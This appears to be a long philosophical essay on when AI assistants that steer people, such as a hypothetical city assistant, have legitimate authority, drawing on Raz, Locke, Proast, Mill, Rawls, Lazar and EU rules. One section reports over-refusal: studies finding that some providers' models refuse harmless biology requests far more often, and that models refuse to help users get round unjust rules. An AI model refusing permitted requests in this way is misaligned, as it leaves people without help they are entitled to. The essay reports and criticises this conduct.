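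| Euros over one year | Lena | Omar |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from staying (*S*) | 480 | 480 |
| One-off cost of leaving (*L*) | 60 | 100 |
| What the rival lacks (*G*) | 120 | 600 |
| Total cost of exit (*L* + *G*) | 180 | 700 |
| Better choice | Leave | Stay |

Each of them loses the smaller of *S* and *L* + *G*, so the restriction costs Lena €180 and Omar €480. The rival reduces Lena's loss without eliminating it, and doesn't reduce Omar's at all. By Steingrüber and Baum's test, Lena is fairly clearly not coerced, while Omar plausibly is. The council could make its assistant worse for Omar by up to another €220 a year before he would gain by leaving, so his staying doesn't show that he is content.

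Over time, one-off costs matter less relative to recurring ones. Over five years, Omar would lose €2,400 by staying and €3,100 by leaving. The right to data portability in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people transfer to another service the data they have provided. This can lower *L*, but Omar would stay even if it removed his €100 entirely. He would benefit far more if the city let him link two assistants, one for travel and one for benefits, because his cost of exit would fall to roughly Lena's. In Jørgensen's terms, claiming child benefit is a formally social option. You can look for another butcher, but if the council accepts claims only through its own assistant, no rival can offer another way to claim.

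Data portability doesn't move a person's friends to the new system either. Suppose Lena arranges lifts to work through a group on the council's assistant. She would lose the group by leaving alone, but nobody would lose it if all the members left together. They might all prefer the rival and still stay, like the two hunters who both hunt hare because each doubts the other will hunt stag.

If the rival also refused to book cars, *G* would include the same €480 that each of them loses now. *L* + *G* would then always exceed *S*, and neither could gain by leaving.

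### Do AI providers refuse the same things?

Refusal rates differ widely between companies' models in at least one field, biology research. *RefusalBench* (2026) found that the odds of a refusal were about 21 times as high with Anthropic's models as with other providers'. For instance, if the others refused 1 per cent of requests, Anthropic's would refuse about 17.5 per cent. The estimate is rough because the comparison covered only 18 models, and its widest margin of error extends down to 5.7 times. Mistral Large 3, a French model, refused just 0.4 per cent of the harmless prompts. These figures include the effect of any filters a company puts around its model, which makes them more useful here, because a researcher who needs an answer doesn't care whether the model or a filter blocked it.

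*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) examined refusals in scenarios on which an earlier generation of models disagreed sharply. OpenAI's o3 refused outright much more often than the other models, while Claude models tended to give at least some explanation. On certain topics, though, all the models refused more than usual. Because these scenarios had divided models, they can't show how often models refuse the same things in ordinary use.

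Regulation could make chatbots respond more alike. California's SB 243 requires chatbot operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis hotlines. *Beyond the Single Turn* (2026), a study of people who turn to chatbots for mental health support, reports that participants sometimes found such generic referrals dismissive or unsafe. The rule may well save lives, but users who feel dismissed can't avoid the referral by switching to another chatbot that the law covers.

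Shared refusals could also make it harder for people to resist bad rules. *Blind Refusal* (2026) found that language models refuse to help users get round unjust or absurd rules because they fail to judge whether the rule deserves to be followed. People have usually found such advice in public forums, where old answers remain available to everyone. If they start asking AI assistants instead, the forums will stop growing, and anyone an assistant refuses will find less advice there. In the notation above, other people's choices would have raised that person's *G*.

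### Why easy exit isn't enough

Even if everyone could leave as easily as Lena, Lazar doesn't think this would give the people who run these systems a right to govern. For one thing, leaving may not protect a person from a system's effects. *Algorithms and the justification of power*, MacInnes's account of a seminar by Lazar, uses the example of someone who finds Twitter unbearable and stays off it, but still has to live with whatever polarisation it causes. Likewise, if most of a city used the assistant that won't buy meat, many butchers would close, and everyone else would have fewer places to buy meat.

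A choice between two terrible systems doesn't give either of them authority, so anyone who defends a system on the grounds that people can leave it still has to explain what makes the alternative acceptable. Lazar adds that the existence of a decent competitor shouldn't justify a bad platform, because the bad platform would be free-riding on the competitor's efforts to govern well. This seems less convincing on its own, since we wouldn't say that a rude baker is free-riding on the polite one across the street. But the objection is stronger when people stay on the bad platform because their friends are there.

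His most important objection is that the freedom to leave gives people no say in how a system works. An operator who tells everyone to "take it or leave it" still makes all the decisions. Steingrüber and Baum could accept this, since they claim only that alternatives prevent coercion.

### A feed without profiling

The EU's Digital Services Act gives people an alternative without making them leave a platform. Article 38 applies to online platforms and search engines that the European Commission has designated as very large, meaning they have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. For each recommender system, they must offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate things about someone, such as their interests or behaviour. A social network could comply by offering a feed of posts from the accounts a user follows, newest first.

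The option required by Article 38 lets people turn down personalised recommendations without losing their contacts, so they give up little by doing so. It also prevents the platform from using what it has inferred about a person to choose what the alternative feed shows them. But the platform still designs that feed, which may be dull or awkward to use, and still decides which posts to remove. Article 38 doesn't require the platform to make this option the default, or to let users install someone else's recommender.

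The article also doesn't prevent a platform from steering everyone in the same direction. A feed could put posts praising the tram at the top of every user's screen without profiling anyone. The city's assistant, with its million users, is far too small for the article to apply. Even if it did apply, it would cover only recommendations, so the assistant could still refuse to book a car.

Article 27 separately requires platforms that offer several recommender options to let users choose between them easily and at any time. Facebook and Instagram had kept switching users who chose the feed without profiling back to the profiled one. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, brought summary proceedings against Meta, and in October 2025 a court in Amsterdam ordered the company to make both apps keep the user's choice.

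## When a steering body has legitimate authority

The Amsterdam court's order to Meta was coercive, since a firm that ignores a court can expect a penalty, but few people would say that the court wronged Meta. Taxes work the same way. Suppose the city's elected council charges every driver €5 for a peak-hour trip, publishes the rate in advance and lets drivers appeal. On most accounts the charge is coercive, because anyone who refuses to pay will eventually lose more than €5, but it can still be fully legitimate.

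An assistant that waits until a resident is too tired to argue before suggesting the tram isn't coercing the resident, but it isn't acting legitimately either. So after we know whether a measure is coercive, we still have to ask whether the body behind it had the right to take it.

To compare the main answers, suppose the assistant starts giving orders. Each evening it tells 40,000 of the city's 200,000 regular peak-hour drivers to leave their cars at home the next morning. Do those drivers have a duty to obey? Most theorists would say that if the assistant has authority, the fact that it gave the order is a reason for them to stay off the road, whatever they think of the order's content.

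### Raz and the adviser who knows better

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that authorities exist to help people do what they already have reason to do. His "service conception", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, combines three claims:

- The dependence thesis: an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. The assistant may consider a resident's travel time and the delay her car causes other people, but not the council's wish to win a prize for green transport.
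- The normal justification thesis: the usual way to show that someone has authority over a person is to show that she will probably act better on the reasons that apply to her if she follows his directives than if she weighs those reasons herself.
- The pre-emption thesis: a directive replaces the reasons for and against the act, instead of being one more reason to weigh alongside them.

There is a good argument for pre-emption, even though it sounds servile. Suppose a resident makes the right choice on 60 mornings out of 100 when she decides for herself, counting everything that matters, including the people stuck behind her. She would be right on 85 if she followed the assistant. If she follows it only when she agrees with it, she will do what she would have done anyway and still be right on 60, so she gains from the assistant only if she stops deciding case by case.

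Critics object that it can't be rational to ignore the facts of a particular case. Raz answers that someone under an order should make an exception only when the order is clearly wrong, such as when her child needs a doctor. She can spot those cases without reconsidering every order.

This kind of authority varies from person to person. A taxi driver who judges traffic better than the assistant has no duty to obey it, even if her neighbour has one. Raz doubted that any state has all the authority it claims.

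The three theses don't require an authority to be human or elected. If the assistant knows better than residents what they have reason to do, it seems to have authority over them, and not only about traffic. A later version might choose better jobs, diets and schools for them than they would choose themselves.

Raz later added a condition that limits this, because on some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. The Encyclopedia gives the example of government psychologists who could direct a man to better friendships than he would form on his own, but he should still choose his own friends. On Raz's view, a very capable AI system's authority would therefore depend almost entirely on how many matters are like friendship in this respect.

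### Being right and being in charge

Democratic theorists object that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to rule. In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund asks anyone who claims to rule by expertise, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, give the example of a brilliant investor whose friend spends on impulse. The investor would manage the friend's money better than the friend does, but still has no right to do so.

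Raz's defenders can say that a person's own money is one of the matters people should decide for themselves. That reply doesn't help with a case from the philosopher Thomas Christiano. George, who opposes the Nazis, agrees to run a chemical weapons factory for them because he would run it worse than anyone else they could find. He is so incompetent that the best way for him to slow production is to do what his superiors tell him. By the normal justification thesis, his superiors therefore have authority over him, which seems absurd.

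Nathan Adams proposes to fix this by requiring that an authority also be trustworthy and recognise the responsibility that comes with changing what other people ought to do. These conditions exclude the Nazis. An AI system might be trustworthy, but it is less clear what it would mean for one to recognise that responsibility.

Raz's stronger argument for states is that they can coordinate people. The 200,000 drivers can't each work out which 40,000 of them should stay at home, so somebody has to choose. But an elected council, a private company or a lottery could do that, and we can't tell from the need for coordination which of them should.

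To calculate the assistant's score of 85, someone also had to decide what counts as the right choice, including how many minutes of a commuter's time cleaner air is worth. Reasonable residents disagree about that, and better traffic forecasts won't settle it. The service conception explains well why residents should often follow the assistant's directions, but it explains much less about who may decide which goals the roads should serve.

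### Did the residents consent?

John Locke held that people are naturally free and equal, so nobody may command another adult without that person's consent. The contemporary philosopher John Simmons accepts this and concludes that states rarely have authority, because few people have consented to one.

Locke hoped to avoid that conclusion by counting continued residence as tacit consent. David Hume replied that this was like carrying a sleeping man onto a ship and telling him he accepts the captain's authority by not jumping into the sea. Hume's argument isn't conclusive, since people can bind themselves to avoid something terrible, as soldiers do when they surrender. But Simmons also requires that everybody understand silence as consent, that people know how and when to object, and that objecting be easy and not do them too much harm. Staying in the town where you were born meets few of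 these conditions.

Another objection is that only someone who already has authority can treat silence as consent. If the chair of a board proposes a meeting on Tuesday and nobody objects, the members have agreed, but their silence would not count as agreement if a window cleaner made the same proposal. A company that announces that anyone who keeps using its app accepts its orders seems to be in much the same position as the window cleaner.

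In the city, the assistant may have authority over residents who knowingly signed up to follow its orders when they had another way to travel and to deal with the council. It has none over Omar, who needs it to claim his benefits. But consent theory also excuses the driver who refuses to sign up because she wants the emptier roads to herself. It seems wrong that she can escape a fair scheme just by withholding her consent.

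### Terms that reasonable people could accept

John Rawls replaced actual consent with a test of what people could reasonably accept. According to his liberal principle of legitimacy, a state may use its power only under a constitution whose essentials reasonable citizens can be expected to endorse. Officials should be able to defend those essentials with "public reasons", which don't depend on any one religion or philosophy of life. For instance, the council could cite asthma and journey times to defend its powers, but not a religious objection to cars.

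Under Estlund's similar acceptability requirement, nobody has authority over other people, or may legitimately coerce them, without a justification that every qualified point of view could accept. "Qualified" excludes views that are, for example, crazy or vicious. He uses the requirement to argue against rule by experts, because even if some people do know best, others can reasonably dispute who those people are.

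Likewise, the assistant's accuracy gives it no authority as long as qualified residents can reasonably doubt that it measures the right things. The council's cap on car trips would probably pass Rawls's test, because he applied it mainly to constitutional essentials and the cap is an ordinary policy. If the constitution is acceptable and the council acted within it, residents who dislike the cap should still comply.

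The main difficulty is deciding who counts as reasonable. A demanding definition might produce agreement, but many people would reject the definition. If it were loose enough to include nearly everyone, they would agree on very little.

Rawls hoped that people could set aside the principles they don't share and build on those they do. Christiano answers with a society in which some people think justice means giving everyone what they deserve, and others disagree. If the society leaves desert out of its institutions, those who believe in it have to live under arrangements they think are unjust, as the others would if desert were included. Leaving out the disputed principle therefore isn't neutral. This seems a serious problem for Rawls's hope of agreement on principles, though less so for Estlund's narrower point that expertise alone doesn't justify authority.

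### One vote each

Christiano's own theory starts from the fact that the residents have to share one set of roads and rules but disagree about which rules are fair. Whatever they decide, some people won't get their way. Christiano argues that they can still treat each other as equals by giving everyone an equal say and then accepting the result.

Suppose they vote for the cap by 520,000 to 480,000. A resident on the losing side may still think the cap is unjust and campaign against it. But if she ignores the cap, she puts her judgement above that of a million other people who each had an equal say. On Christiano's account, she therefore has a duty to comply, whether or not the majority was right.

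Christiano argues that an equal say matters more than a resident's other beliefs about justice because justice has to be visible. The residents disagree about what justice requires, so they can't all see that the cap is just, but they can all see that everyone had one vote. Critics doubt that visibility is important enough to outweigh a policy's actual injustice, and a suburb that loses every vote might well share that doubt. Christiano's theory does, however, deny a majority the authority to take away a minority's basic equality, because the majority's authority came from treating people as equals.

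Executive bodies have only the authority they need to carry out what the assembly decides. The assistant could therefore order 40,000 drivers to stay at home if the council had voted for the cap and told it to apply the cap this way, but it could not lower the cap to 120,000, even if its model predicted that residents would be happier.

### Looking officials in the eye

Suppose the council's engineers can cut off any household's benefits overnight, without giving a reason, but have never done it. The philosopher Philip Pettit would say that they still dominate every resident who depends on the assistant. He thinks an unchecked power to interfere makes people unfree even if nobody uses it, just as a slave is unfree even under a kind master.

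People pass Pettit's "eyeball test" if they can look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. A resident who keeps her complaints about the council out of her chats with the assistant, because the same assistant handles her child benefit, would fail it. Pettit has a companion test for relations with the state. People pass it if they can put a decision that goes against them down to bad luck, with no reason to suspect that someone powerful is working against them. On his view, this is possible only if citizens share equally in controlling what the state does.

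Even with a good record, the assistant would have legitimate authority only if residents had known rules, an independent tribunal that could reverse the assistant's decisions, and a way to remove the people in charge.

Lazar objects that nobody can eliminate the possibility of domination, and that trying would be undesirable. Any tribunal strong enough to check the council has power of its own, and a large enough group of neighbours could always gang up on one household. He would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference. He also thinks that Pettit's ideal mixes concerns about liberty, equality and collective self-government that are clearer when considered separately. These objections are a good reason not to require a complete absence of domination. The eyeball test is still useful, because it picks up a harm that wouldn't appear in any record of what the council has done.

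### What, how and who

Lazar's own account draws on several of these theories. Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, asks three questions of anyone with power over others:

- What do they use it for? They need ends that justify using power at all.
- How do they use it? They should have no more power than those ends require, and follow rules that people know in advance. They should treat like cases alike, and people should be able to see the evidence against them, appeal and hold the powerful to account.
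- Who are they? They need a right to this power, which for governing comes from the community through democratic procedures.

The €5 charge could pass on all three counts. The assistant that waits until people are tired might serve a good end, but it fails on procedure because people can't contest a tactic they don't know about.

Good ends and good procedures can't make up for lacking the right to decide. Lazar's example is the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its decisions about users' posts. He finds the board's rulings often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but he thinks it has no authority to govern because it exists only by the company's decision. He makes a related complaint about the companies that align language models with human values. At best their methods improve what the models do, but the companies still choose the values by themselves, largely out of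 sight.

Lazar argues that the demands of legitimacy grow with the stakes and are strictest for those who govern. A company can set whatever rules it likes for its own chess app, such as banning certain openings. It is harder to defend that freedom when the company runs an assistant through which a million people claim benefits.

### The secret litter constables

Lazar also argues that power must be publicly knowable, meaning that reasonably competent citizens can work out whether those who govern them have the right to govern and do so properly.

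Part of the argument is practical, since nobody can hold officials to rules without knowing whether the officials follow them. But Lazar thinks that publicity is also part of what authority is. He compares authorising a government with giving consent. If you lend someone your car while you are abroad, your neighbour will have reason to stop them driving off unless you have told her or given them the keys. Consent given in ignorance is doubtful, and so is authorisation by people who don't know what they are authorising. To withdraw their authorisation, they also need to know whether it is still in force.

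Lazar then imagines a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random and notifies them privately, and nobody keeps a record. The next day one of them tells you to pick up some litter that you didn't drop. Neither you nor anyone nearby can find out whether she is a constable. He concludes that the town tried to give these people authority and failed.

A police officer who loses her badge for an afternoon keeps her authority, because somebody could still ring the station and check. The litter constables lack authority because nobody could ever check, which is a fairly extreme form of secrecy. For most real systems, it is more useful to ask how hard it is to check.

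Lazar thinks the powerful owe explanations mainly to the whole political community, not just to the person affected by a decision. Suppose a body with no right to decide orders a driver off the road on a morning when she should have stayed at home. She may have little to complain about, but everyone else does, because they had a right to settle who makes such decisions.

Residents would need to know how the assistant picks the 40,000 drivers, who can change that method, and what happens when someone appeals. The council would not have to explain every order or publish every line of code. If the method is a neural network whose choices even its engineers can't explain, residents may be unable to tell whether it treats similar cases alike. The council would then have a reason to use a simpler method, even one that predicted traffic less well.

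### Do theories of the state fit automated decisions?

Stone and Mittelstadt doubt that theories written for states can simply be applied to automated decisions. They are concerned with cases where automation gives someone new power. A bank that already has the right to refuse loans may not need a new justification for using software to do it. But an outside company does need one when it gains influence over a public decision, as Northpointe did with COMPAS, a tool that American courts have used to estimate how likely defendants are to reoffend.

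Consent is a poor test of a steering body's legitimacy. It has to be informed, and people often don't know that software is assessing them or couldn't understand how. It also has to be voluntary, but a defendant can't choose a court that doesn't use risk scores. People with little money have the fewest alternatives, so if consent were the test, they would be the most likely to end up under illegitimate systems. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can justify automated decisions only when little is at stake.

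Public reasons can't settle every question a designer faces. Citizens may agree on freedom of speech and equal votes, but designers have to make much finer choices. A tool like COMPAS will flag some people who would never have reoffended and miss others who will, and reducing one kind of error usually means accepting more of the other. Reasonable people will disagree about how many people a court should detain unnecessarily to prevent one crime, and no shared principle is precise enough to settle the disagreement.

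Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation. Legislatures already decide who may sell insurance, how much capital an insurer needs and which kinds of discrimination are illegal, but they let insurers set the premiums. Legislatures could similarly set limits for automated decisions and leave the technical work to experts. The resulting legitimacy would be a matter of degree, because rich people have more influence than poor people in every real democracy.

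This seems the most practical of the three, but it leaves many decisions to whoever works within the limits. A law telling courts to use an "accurate and fair" tool would again leave the question about errors to Northpointe. The legislature would have to set the balance itself, or at least name a public body to do so.

### Letting the public align an AI system

A similar debate concerns who should choose the values that AI systems follow. Steingrüber and Baum compare leaving the choice to experts in ethics with leaving it to the people affected. They point out that training methods don't settle who should choose. A developer can train a model on a written list of principles whether philosophers wrote the list or the public voted on it.

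One argument for letting the public decide is that large groups can be wiser than their members. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, if 1,001 voters each have an independent 52 per cent chance of being right on a yes-or-no question, the majority will be right about 90 per cent of the time. With 10,001 voters, it will almost never be wrong. Steingrüber and Baum are rightly cautious about the theorem. Real voters influence one another, and they would be even less independent if they had all asked the same assistant. If voters are more often wrong than right, a larger electorate makes the majority more likely to be wrong. The theorem also assumes that there is a correct answer, which people dispute in ethics. Experts could also vote among themselves and benefit from the same effect.

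The other argument is that nobody can prove which values are correct, so a company may be coercing people without justification when it builds its own values into a system they depend on, as with the assistant that won't buy meat. If the people affected chose the values, that might justify the coercion. Steingrüber and Baum raise two objections to this.

Some critics ask what justifies the procedure for a vote or deliberation. Any such procedure needs rules about who takes part and how their views count, and those rules embody values that some people could reasonably reject. Another vote can't settle which rules to use, because it would need rules too. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that voting alone creates legitimacy. It gives little reason to prefer experts, though, since someone also has to decide who the experts are. Christiano would say that equal votes treat people as equals,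 so their justification doesn't depend on an earlier vote.

They also worry that people who disagree deeply will agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator". Every resident might accept that the assistant shouldn't lie or take bribes, but that doesn't settle whether the last car slot should go to a nurse or a plumber. If developers fill in the rest, they are again imposing their own values.

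A majority vote could produce much more detailed rules than unanimous agreement, but the losing side would have to live under values it rejects. So a public process can't give an AI system detailed guidance that everyone endorses. Defenders of such a process need an argument like Christiano's, that outvoted people can have a duty to accept a result they think is wrong. Steingrüber and Baum suggest combining expert judgement with public participation, and adding safeguards to stop any one system from becoming unavoidable.

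### Acceptance is a different question

In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026), the legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses "legitimacy" in Max Weber's sense of public acceptance. He worries that an AI system could work well and still provoke a revolt because people don't accept that its makers should be in charge. He thinks this happened with social media, which gave far more people a voice but still left the public asking why a few companies should set the rules for speech.

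Abiri proposes that institutions people already recognise as authoritative, such as legislatures and regulators, should adopt the rules for important AI systems. Those in charge should explain the rules in familiar forms, including plain-language rulebooks and a public log of changes. People should also be able to get an impartial review of a decision, and a remedy if it was wrong.

Most of this would also help to meet Lazar's requirements, but people can still believe an authority is legitimate when it isn't justified. Volkswagen and Enron had good reputations until people found out what they were doing. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people become less willing to question an institution as they rely on it every day, which makes approval especially weak evidence that a hard-to-avoid system is legitimate.

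Abiri cites a 2021 study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that putting a policy into legal form made people in China see it as more legitimate, even when the policy was online censorship and the law came without guaranteed rights or independent courts. Signs of fair treatment, such as a respectful hearing, had a larger effect. Abiri warns that companies could publish rules and set up review boards for show while changing little.

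## Why disagreement is tolerated, and when uniformity may be required

A council may be entitled to cap car trips without being entitled to make residents agree with the cap. Few people in seventeenth-century Europe would have accepted a similar limit on a ruler's authority over religion. Most Protestants and Catholics thought a ruler had a duty to support the true faith and suppress error. Mark Goldie, who edited Locke's *A Letter Concerning Toleration and Other Writings* (2010), warns against attributing this view to unthinking bigotry, since countless sermons and treatises argued for it. One of the best-known arguments for toleration was that force can't change what people believe.

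### Locke and Proast on force and belief

Locke, in his *Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689), argued that a ruler's power is limited to outward force, such as prison or confiscation, while religion consists in what a person inwardly believes. He held that nobody can believe on command. A ruler can make people go to the official church, but in Locke's view those who go without believing only add hypocrisy to their other sins. He wrote that "it is one thing to persuade, another to command", and he allowed rulers to argue with their subjects, as anyone may.

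Locke also argued that people set up governments to protect their lives, liberty and property, and that nobody could sensibly leave the choice of their faith to someone else. He added that rulers disagree about religion as much as everyone else does, so if people had to adopt their ruler's religion, their salvation would depend on where they were born.

Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied within a year in *The Argument of the Letter Concerning Toleration, Briefly Consider'd and Answer'd* (1690). He granted that force can't convince anyone, but observed that most people pick up their religion from their upbringing or from someone they admire, and then grow fond of it because it is theirs. They study only their own side's arguments and get angry with anyone who suggests looking at the other's. Proast argued that moderate penalties might make such people listen, and so serve the truth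 "indirectly and at a distance". He compared them to a traveller who has taken the wrong road and ignores all advice, but may stop and think if he finds "Thorns and Briars" in it.

Proast didn't want to burn or starve anyone. He thought cruelty puts people off the religion that uses it, and makes onlookers suspect that the victims have good reasons for holding out. In his view, the right penalty was whatever would ordinarily get people of common sense to weigh the question carefully, though he declined to say how severe that was.

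Proast's reply is a good one, because Locke had claimed that force is useless and Proast needed to find only one use for it. Modern states do something similar. Police in England offer many drivers caught speeding a road safety course instead of a fine and penalty points, and the drivers don't have to agree with the instructor.

### What ends the penalty

Proast's penalty is a threat, though a small penalty might not coerce anyone. He said it was meant to make people pay attention, which puts his proposal somewhere between steering people toward an argument and enforcing its conclusion. We can tell which it would be in practice by asking what someone has to do to make the penalty stop.

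The speeding driver can leave at the end of the course even if he isn't convinced. But Proast wanted to penalize people who refused to embrace the clergy's doctrine, and he admitted that someone who thought hard and still disagreed would go on suffering "some tolerable Inconveniences". In the city, the council could charge €2 for a car slot unless the resident first spent two minutes reading a comparison with the tram. That would be an honest application of Proast's idea. The charge would just be a fine for driving if it ended only when she booked the tram.

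Locke stressed this gap. In *A third letter for toleration* (1692), he wrote that professing a religion in words is the easiest thing in the world, and it was all the penalties required. English law had fined people for missing church and left them alone once they attended. Locke compared this to treating someone as a mathematician because he has sat through a talk on mathematics. He had asked people of all ranks about these laws, and it had never occurred to many of them that the purpose was to make them study religion. The fines also applied to dissenters who had studied the question for years, but spared everyone who had conformed without thinking.

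Locke doubted, too, that moderate penalties would stay moderate. He listed what Elizabeth I's parliaments had done to people who stayed away from church:

| Year | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 1559 | 1 shilling for each Sunday or holy day missed |
| 1581 | £20 (400 shillings) a month, and prison for not paying |
| 1587 | Loss of all goods and two-thirds of their land for those who stopped paying |
| 1593 | Prison, then exile and loss of property; death for those who refused to leave or came back |

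Proast had conceded that all who refuse lesser penalties "must at last fall under the stroke" of the sword. In a sense this is also true of parking fines, but almost anyone can comply by moving a car. People can't drop a conviction at will, so the harshest penalties will fall on those who believe most sincerely.

Proast wanted rulers to use force only on behalf of the true religion. Locke replied that the King of Denmark is as much a judge of which religion is true in Copenhagen as the King of England is at home, and each will use force for his own church. Proast answered that people whom a mistaken ruler penalises will examine the question and come to know better where the truth lies. Some of them may, but many will probably attend the ruler's church without examining the question.

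Force is also no way to distinguish prejudice from truth. Locke compared a Muslim who has never questioned that the Quran is the word of God with a Christian who has never questioned the Bible. Both take their scripture on trust, so if that habit deserves a penalty, both should be penalized.

### Waldron's criticism

Nearly three centuries later, the philosopher Jeremy Waldron took Proast's side on the main point. In *Locke, Toleration and the Rationality of Persecution* (1988), he calls Locke's case "inadequate and unconvincing". People can't choose their beliefs directly, but a government can control much of what their beliefs depend on, such as the books they read and the teachers they hear. If it burns every copy of a heretical book, it may prevent a whole population from believing what the book says. Waldron also complains that Locke mostly tells persecutors they are wasting their time,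 when he should tell them they are wronging their victims.

Locke's defenders disagree about what his argument was. *Lockean toleration and the victim's perspective* reads it as a psychological claim that persecution fails because of how its victims react. Bou-Habib (2003), in *Locke, Sincerity and the Rationality of Persecution*, accepts that the argument about belief fails, but thinks Locke's main point was that force can't give people the right intentions. Tate (2010), in *Locke, Rationality and Persecution*, says Waldron and Bou-Habib are both mistaken. In a later chapter on the reply to Proast, Tate says Locke abandoned the claim that persecution is irrational but still had other arguments for toleration.

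The other arguments seem better, because biased rulers, rising penalties and careless conformists would all be good reasons to reject Proast's scheme even if force sometimes changed minds. These arguments are weaker against the method Waldron describes, which works without penalizing believers. An assistant that left the case against the cap out of every answer would be using that method.

### Mill on silence and social pressure

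John Stuart Mill's arguments in *On Liberty* (1859) deal with this better, because they don't depend on suppression failing. A suppressed opinion may be true, or it may be partly true and supply what the accepted view lacks. Even if it is completely false, people who never hear the truth challenged will come to hold it as a prejudice and eventually forget what it means. These losses grow as censorship becomes more effective, and they fall on everyone who might have heard the opinion as well as on the person who held it.

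Locke wrote that truth "would do well enough if she were once left to shift for herself". Mill was less hopeful. He called the idea that truth always triumphs over persecution a pleasant falsehood, though he expected open discussion to correct errors over time. The persuasion experiments give some reason to doubt that, since people felt just as well informed by inaccurate claims as by accurate ones. But censorship would be no improvement if the censor couldn't tell true claims from false ones either.

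Mill thought that public opinion in the England of his day silenced more people than the law did. Social pressure, he wrote, "leaves fewer means of escape", because it reaches into the details of daily life. Losing their livelihood could silence people without a private income as effectively as prison.

This is hard to apply, because Mill also thought that we may avoid people whose opinions we dislike, and even warn our friends about them. If three customers snub a shopkeeper, he has no real complaint against any of them. If the whole town refuses to deal with him, each person may still be doing only what Mill allows, yet he has to keep quiet or move away. It seems best to consider how much he depends on the people who disapprove, just as we consider how hard it is to leave an AI system. Neighbours seldom all act together, but a single setting could make the city's assistant stop helping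 anyone who defends an unpopular view.

### Why informed people go on disagreeing

Mill shows why disagreement is useful. John Rawls, in *Political Liberalism* (1993), asked why it persists among people who are informed, sincere and willing to listen. His answer was a list of ordinary difficulties that he called the burdens of judgment:

- The evidence is complex and points in different directions.
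- People who agree on what is relevant may still weigh it differently.
- Concepts are vague and leave hard cases open.
- Each person's experience of life affects how they judge evidence and values.
- There are often good considerations of different kinds on both sides.
- No set of institutions has room for every value, so some have to give way.

Two residents could accept the same figures on asthma and travel times and still disagree about the cap, because one has nursed an asthmatic child and the other drives a disabled father to the hospital. Their disagreement doesn't come from a mistake that a better briefing would correct.

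Rawls concluded that disagreement is the normal result of people reasoning freely. He also claimed that only the oppressive use of state power can keep a society sharing a single comprehensive doctrine, meaning a religion or philosophy that covers most of what matters in life. He thought this was as true of Kant's or Mill's liberalism as of Catholicism.

Some apparent counterexamples fall outside the claim. Chemists agree freely about water, but that agreement isn't about how to live. Nearly everyone now condemns slavery, but that is one moral judgment, which people can reach from many different doctrines. Monks share a comprehensive doctrine without the state enforcing it, but monasteries recruit people who already believe, and those who stop believing can leave.

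Pitcairn Island is a more serious test. A Seventh-day Adventist missionary arrived there in 1886, and within a few years nearly the whole population of a little over a hundred had converted, though no state forced them to. By 2000, only about eight of the forty or so remaining islanders regularly went to services. One small island can't prove much, but its history suggests that people can freely agree on a whole way of life more easily than they can maintain that agreement.

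Rawls's claim seems too strong in one respect. Families and neighbours can keep a faith going for generations through the kind of pressure Mill described, with no help from the state. The claim is more plausible if it covers pressure of any sort and is limited to large populations over long periods. Even then, it gives no reason to suspect oppression when people agree about something narrower. Rawls also wasn't considering a population that gets most of its answers from one source. Such people might come to agree without anyone penalising them, and without doing much reasoning of their own.

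### The Axiom of Rational Convergence

A recent dispute about AI concerns whether disagreement would disappear if people could think well enough. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) criticise much of the thinking about AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the right goals) for relying, often implicitly, on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence". The axiom is that rational agents with enough time, information and reasoning ability, and without bias or coercion, would eventually agree on a single correct set of beliefs, values or plans.

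They compare the axiom to Euclid's parallel postulate, which mathematicians can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They drop the axiom, treat disagreement as permanent, and ask how people can live together despite it. They also warn that trying to put one vision of human values into practice "risks becoming coercive", because it treats views that don't fit as illegitimate.

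Leibo and colleagues propose four principles for designing AI systems:

1. **Contextual grounding.** A system should know about the setting it works in, including people's roles and local customs. A joke that suits a comedy-writing assistant may be out of place in technical support.
2. **Community customisation.** Communities should be able to shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society.
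3. **Continual adaptation.** A system should keep learning what is appropriate from people's approval and disapproval.
4. **Polycentric governance.** Users, developers, platforms and regulators should each make some of the decisions, with overlapping responsibilities.

These would make it harder for one developer to impose its values on everyone, but would create new risks. A system that learns from disapproval can learn a majority's prejudices, which was Mill's worry about society. When a community customises its assistant, someone has to speak for the community, and its dissenters may find the result more oppressive than a bland global default. Leibo and colleagues also go too far when they decline to assume that views will converge on any kind of question, including factual ones. They partly take this back by allowing that better information can settle some disagreements.

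Many of the people they criticise would deny holding the axiom. Many of them think a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal, which is nearly the opposite of expecting intelligence to produce shared values. They see the main difficulty as getting an AI system to care about what people want, or at least not to kill them.

The main example Leibo and colleagues give is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a 2004 paper by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. He proposed that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if we knew more, thought faster and "had grown up farther together". Leibo and colleagues quote his definition up to that phrase and replace the rest with "etc.", leaving out the next words, which restrict the proposal to cases "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges". Yudkowsky also wanted the AI to require more agreement the more narrowly it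 would steer the future. So he treated convergence as something to be discovered, rather than assuming that all human values converge, and gave the AI no mandate where convergence is missing.

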